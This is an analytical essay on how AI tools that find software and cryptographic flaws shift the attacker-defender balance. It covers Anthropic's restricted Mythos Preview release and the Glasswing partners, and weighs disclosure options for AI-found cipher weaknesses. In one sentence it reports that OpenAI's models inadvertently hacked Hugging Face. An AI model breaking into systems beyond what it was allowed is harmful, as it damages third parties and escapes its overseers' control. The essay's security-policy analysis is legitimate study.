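With instant patching, defenders are much safer at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.1. If they patch 90% of what they find, they are slightly worse off at 0.99 than at 0.1. If they patch half or less, better search tools help attackers at every value of p. A tool that finds almost every flaw therefore makes people safer only if someone also writes the patches and users install them.

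Some organizations do this much better than others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's model to "trailing-edge" organizations, as opposed to the leading technology companies that routinely invest heavily in security. A browser company might move quickly from the first row of the table to the bottom of the second column. A hospital that installs updates months late could stay in the last column for as long as its old software runs.

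### What a head start can do

Restricted access lets defenders use a new tool before attackers can. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side independently has a probability p = 0.1 of finding each one. If defenders patch everything they find, attackers have a 61% chance of finding at least one unpatched flaw. If defenders then get a model that raises their p to 0.9 while attackers keep their old tools, that chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)^10, or about 10%.

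If attackers later get an equally good model and its discoveries are independent, their chance goes back up to 61%, so the head start protected people only while it lasted. Defenders can keep the advantage if they have a better model by then. With defenders at 0.99 and attackers at 0.9, the attackers' chance is about 9%.

Defenders can also keep the advantage if their model and the attackers' model tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case, the attackers' new model finds only flaws that defenders have already patched. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that such overlap favors the defender, and they thought the flaws found by highly optimized search tools might overlap more than those found by human experts. They called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but expected it to favor defenders decisively in the long run if tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers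 introduced new ones.

Their model has only one round, so it can't represent a head start directly, or a defender who patches while the attacker is still searching. It also treats all defenders as one party, although a software maker, a hospital and a person with an old phone differ greatly in their ability to respond.

A lead may be less useful outside software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) considers what happens when AI in some field nears the best possible performance, leaving leading developers little advantage. Safety then depends on whether the capability itself favors attack or defense. Software looks relatively promising, since a defender who has found and fixed every flaw leaves nothing to attack. But even a very good protein model might not make it easy to find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker model.

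### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company expected other developers, including some that might not be careful about who used their models, to reach similar abilities before long. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important software before then.

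The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a tool that finds flaws for defenders may also help attackers find and exploit them, and that researchers have many open questions about how to steer the balance toward safety. To limit this risk, Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

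Anthropic promised these groups up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. It also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed, as far as it could disclose them.

*Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called this a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card (a report on a model's abilities and safety) without selling the model.

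Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave three examples:

- A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It had gone unnoticed for 27 years.
- A flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for encoding and decoding video, was 16 years old. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.
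- Several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine when combined.

The maintainers had patched all of these by the time of the announcement, but Anthropic didn't say what share of the thousands of flaws maintainers had patched overall. In the ten-flaw case, that share matters at least as much as the number of flaws found. If maintainers had patched only a few, anyone who built a similar model could find many of the same flaws still open.

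For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document describing the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written the document by April.

On October 6, Anthropic widened access through its Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals can now apply for one of three tiers, depending on their work. Each tier includes the company's most capable models, with fewer of the automatic filters that block risky requests. Members of Project Glasswing move to the "Specialized Access" tier. Before this change, Anthropic had chosen nearly all the users itself for about six months.

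This is a form of structured access. It has an advantage over a fixed delay because Anthropic can admit more defenders as it learns which controls work, and can remove users who break the rules. In April it said it would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model. The main risk is that an attacker gets through the vetting or steals an approved user's account.

### Was it marketing?

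A company that calls its own model too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors how good the model is. Critics made a similar complaint about GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic had a particular reason to attract investors in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both aiming for potentially record-breaking IPOs.

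The evidence for Mythos Preview is stronger, because outsiders can check it. Maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux patched the reported flaws, which they would be unlikely to do if the flaws weren't real, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Anthropic also gave up general sales of its best model for a time. This suggests that the danger was real, though it doesn't rule out a marketing motive for the announcement.

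The total of "thousands" is harder to check than the examples. A hash shows that Anthropic wrote something down, but until the company publishes the details, outsiders can't tell whether it describes a serious flaw.

### Did it favor large companies?

Most of the launch partners Anthropic chose were already rich and well defended. They got early use of a tool that smaller competitors couldn't buy. This might also have improved the security products that partners such as CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco sell.

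The best reply is that these organizations maintain software that almost everyone uses. When Apple or Microsoft fixes an operating system, it can send the patch to small businesses as well as banks. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework favors telling defenders who can spread a solution easily, and Anthropic chose sensibly by that standard.

The argument is weaker for open-source software, where a few volunteers may maintain a program that thousands of companies depend on. Anthropic let such maintainers apply for access, but its cash donations came to only 4% of the value of the credits it offered. Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A project that put in 100 million tokens of code and got back 10 million would pay $3,750. A company can easily afford that, but a volunteer might not be able to, and would still have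 to find time to write the patches.

Shapiro and Siegel doubt that officials could pick the right experts, and the same concern applies to a company choosing whom to invite. The October program partly addresses this concern because professionals can ask to join.

### How soon did others catch up?

OpenAI caught up with Anthropic in less than five months. On September 1 it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Axios reported that OpenAI would soon release the model broadly but would at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI's decision to restrict access extended the defenders' lead beyond what Anthropic could have achieved alone.

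Open-weight models were also improving. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in August that they lagged behind closed models by four to seven months. If that was right, the public could have downloaded a model similar to Mythos Preview between August and November. But the lag may have been longer for an unusually large advance, and the open model Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models in July.

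Anthropic expected the lead to be short. On August 27 it joined OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies in an open letter warning that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes the letter as saying, "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." The signers were particularly worried about hospitals and water treatment plants, which were not among Anthropic's launch partners.

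Limiting the number of customers also does nothing about accidents inside a lab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent this.

Project Glasswing can have a lasting benefit despite rivals' progress. If a maintainer patched a flaw in June and users installed the patch, a criminal with an equally good model in December can't use that flaw against them. Rivals' progress does limit the time left to patch other flaws. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that finding ways to push the balance toward defense is probably more useful than working out which side has the advantage. By that standard, Glasswing could be worthwhile even if attackers remained ahead in many areas.

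### How the case differs from GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers time to study a danger, but as the Electronic Frontier Foundation complained, no manufacturer could fix it. That complaint doesn't apply to Glasswing, because Anthropic's partners could fix the flaws that Mythos Preview found, often before anyone else knew about them.

The two companies also gave early users different jobs. OpenAI's partners studied GPT-2 and its possible effects. Anthropic's partners searched their own products for flaws, so they had a strong reason to take part and act on the results.

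OpenAI planned to release GPT-2's weights eventually, so its control over the model was temporary. Anthropic has kept its own model's weights private and widened access by vetting users. It can therefore respond if a new kind of misuse appears, which OpenAI could not do after it released the full model in November 2019.

Both delays depended on how quickly others could build something similar. Two students built a model similar to GPT-2 after six months. The developer that most clearly matched Mythos Preview was one of the world's largest AI companies. Restraint is easier to sustain when there are few rivals, though foreign developers and thieves have less reason to cooperate.

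### Weaknesses in ciphers

Until late 2026, Anthropic published at least some of its models' discoveries about cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported results on HAWK, a scheme for signing digital messages, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. The results didn't affect any system in use.

Publishing the findings was an easy decision under the 2020 framework. Experts were still considering HAWK and several other schemes as new standards, so defenders could avoid the weakness with little difficulty by changing HAWK or not adopting it. Willison (2026) quoted the view that this was about the best time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world was already moving to new standards and could test them before relying on them.

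In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. Because the problem is mathematical, a software maker can't remove it by correcting a line of code. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

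The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics, and the companies said their findings didn't affect NIST's existing standards for it. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had told operators of national security systems to speed up the switch. Eight technology companies urged everyone else to do the same.

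Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the discoveries. He told organizations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography could be at risk (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). These two methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments.

Anthropic and OpenAI told the public that the weaknesses existed and what to do about them. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

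### The reported pause

The joint statement didn't mention a pause in research, but several news reports did. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether they all had.

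A Reuters story, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, was more definite. It cited two people familiar with the matter who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. Google had nearly halted its cryptography research in November, and one source said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. Anthropic published other cryptography results on November 30, but it could have finished that work before the pause.

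The same sources said the NSA was considering much stricter rules. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency might get the first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

### Does delay help when replacing a cipher takes years?

Several factors in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework favor withholding the methods for now, but they don't favor withholding the warning.

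Defenders can already switch to post-quantum methods without knowing how the weaknesses work. A bank can do so after reading a short official notice. The details would help most defenders little, but they could let an attacker who knows only that a weakness exists exploit it.

Deploying the solution takes a lot of work, because companies have to find every place they use the old methods and replace them without breaking their connections to customers and suppliers. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the weaknesses first, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, and they had originally planned to take several years. Security researchers usually wait at most a few months before publishing a software flaw, which would be far too short here.

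Because what these methods protect is important, a mistake would also do more damage, and some of it would be impossible to repair. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Switching to a new method protects future messages but not copies that have already been collected. Those copies stay secret only while attackers don't know how to decrypt them, so publishing a way to do it could cause harm even after everyone has switched.

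Restricting access helps less, however, if attackers would find the weaknesses anyway, which is called counterfactual possession. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that other capable groups could too, and the public warning may encourage them to look. The formula for expected harm from the voice-cloning example, (c + (1 − c)a)(1 − m), shows how much this matters. Here c is the chance that attackers would find a usable weakness by themselves before defenders had switched. As before, a is the chance that disclosure equips attackers who would not have found one, and m is the share of harm that disclosure helps defenders prevent. The numbers are invented.

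| What the labs disclose | a | m | Expected harm if c = 0.2 | Expected harm if c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A warning | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| A warning and the methods | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

Publishing the methods more than doubles the expected harm compared with a warning alone if attackers probably won't find the weakness themselves, but makes almost no difference if they probably will. A warning is better than silence in both cases, and much better when independent discovery is likely. A government that thinks its rivals are close to the same discovery therefore has more reason to speed up the switch than to tighten secrecy.

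Theft would have much the same effect as independent discovery. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work. Limiting how many people know the methods reduces this risk, as does stopping the research before it produces a complete attack.

Defenders could gain more lasting protection by making ciphers easier to replace. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA also wants operators to build "crypto-agility," the ability to change cryptographic methods without rebuilding whole systems. An organization with this ability could respond to the next weakness within weeks, so researchers would not have to keep their methods secret for as long.

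### Slower disclosure or slower research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who shared the 2012 Turing Award, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she argued that cryptography is strong because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it. She also thought that nobody could count on keeping mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few AI labs. If American labs stop looking for weaknesses, a rival may find the next one first, and defenders will get no warning.

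Anthropic and OpenAI cited her essay with approval in their joint statement, the day after she published it. The companies wrote that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. That seems hard to reconcile with the reports that they had paused their own research, unless they saw the pause as a short exception.

Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, since she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. Her argument is still strong for research on methods that people are about to adopt. Every organization that follows the NSA's advice will depend on post-quantum cryptography, and it would be much better to find a weakness in it now than in ten years.

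Her argument is weaker for the older methods. Defenders already know they have to replace them, so they would learn little they need from turning a known weakness into a complete attack, and the attack would be worth stealing. Pausing only that work would hold defenders back much less than pausing all cryptography research. It is unclear from the reports which kind of pause the NSA asked for.

Another drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check what the labs say. Anthropic's November results concerned lattice-based cryptography, one of the main foundations of the post-quantum methods. Because the company had published them, Goldwasser could judge that an attack on today's systems would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions." Nobody outside a small group can make a similar judgment about the December findings. Everyone else has to trust the companies and the government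 when they say that the threat isn't immediate and that the new standards are safe. The warning itself also caused alarm, and Reuters reported a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography.

Disclosing a weakness to the NSA also differs from disclosing it to a software maker, which nearly always wants to fix its product. The NSA protects American systems, but it is also the country's main eavesdropping agency, so it could use the same weakness to read other people's messages. In December it urged organizations to abandon the weak methods quickly, which would make the discovery less useful for spying. But if it sees later discoveries first, it could be tempted to keep some of them secret for a while. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when." Other governments and foreign companies that use the same cryptography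 have less reason to agree.

The labs could reduce these problems by showing the methods in confidence to a few independent cryptographers from several countries. These cryptographers could check that the post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the labs have described the threat accurately. The group would have to be small, because every additional person makes a leak more likely, but it would not have to include anyone whose job is to break codes.
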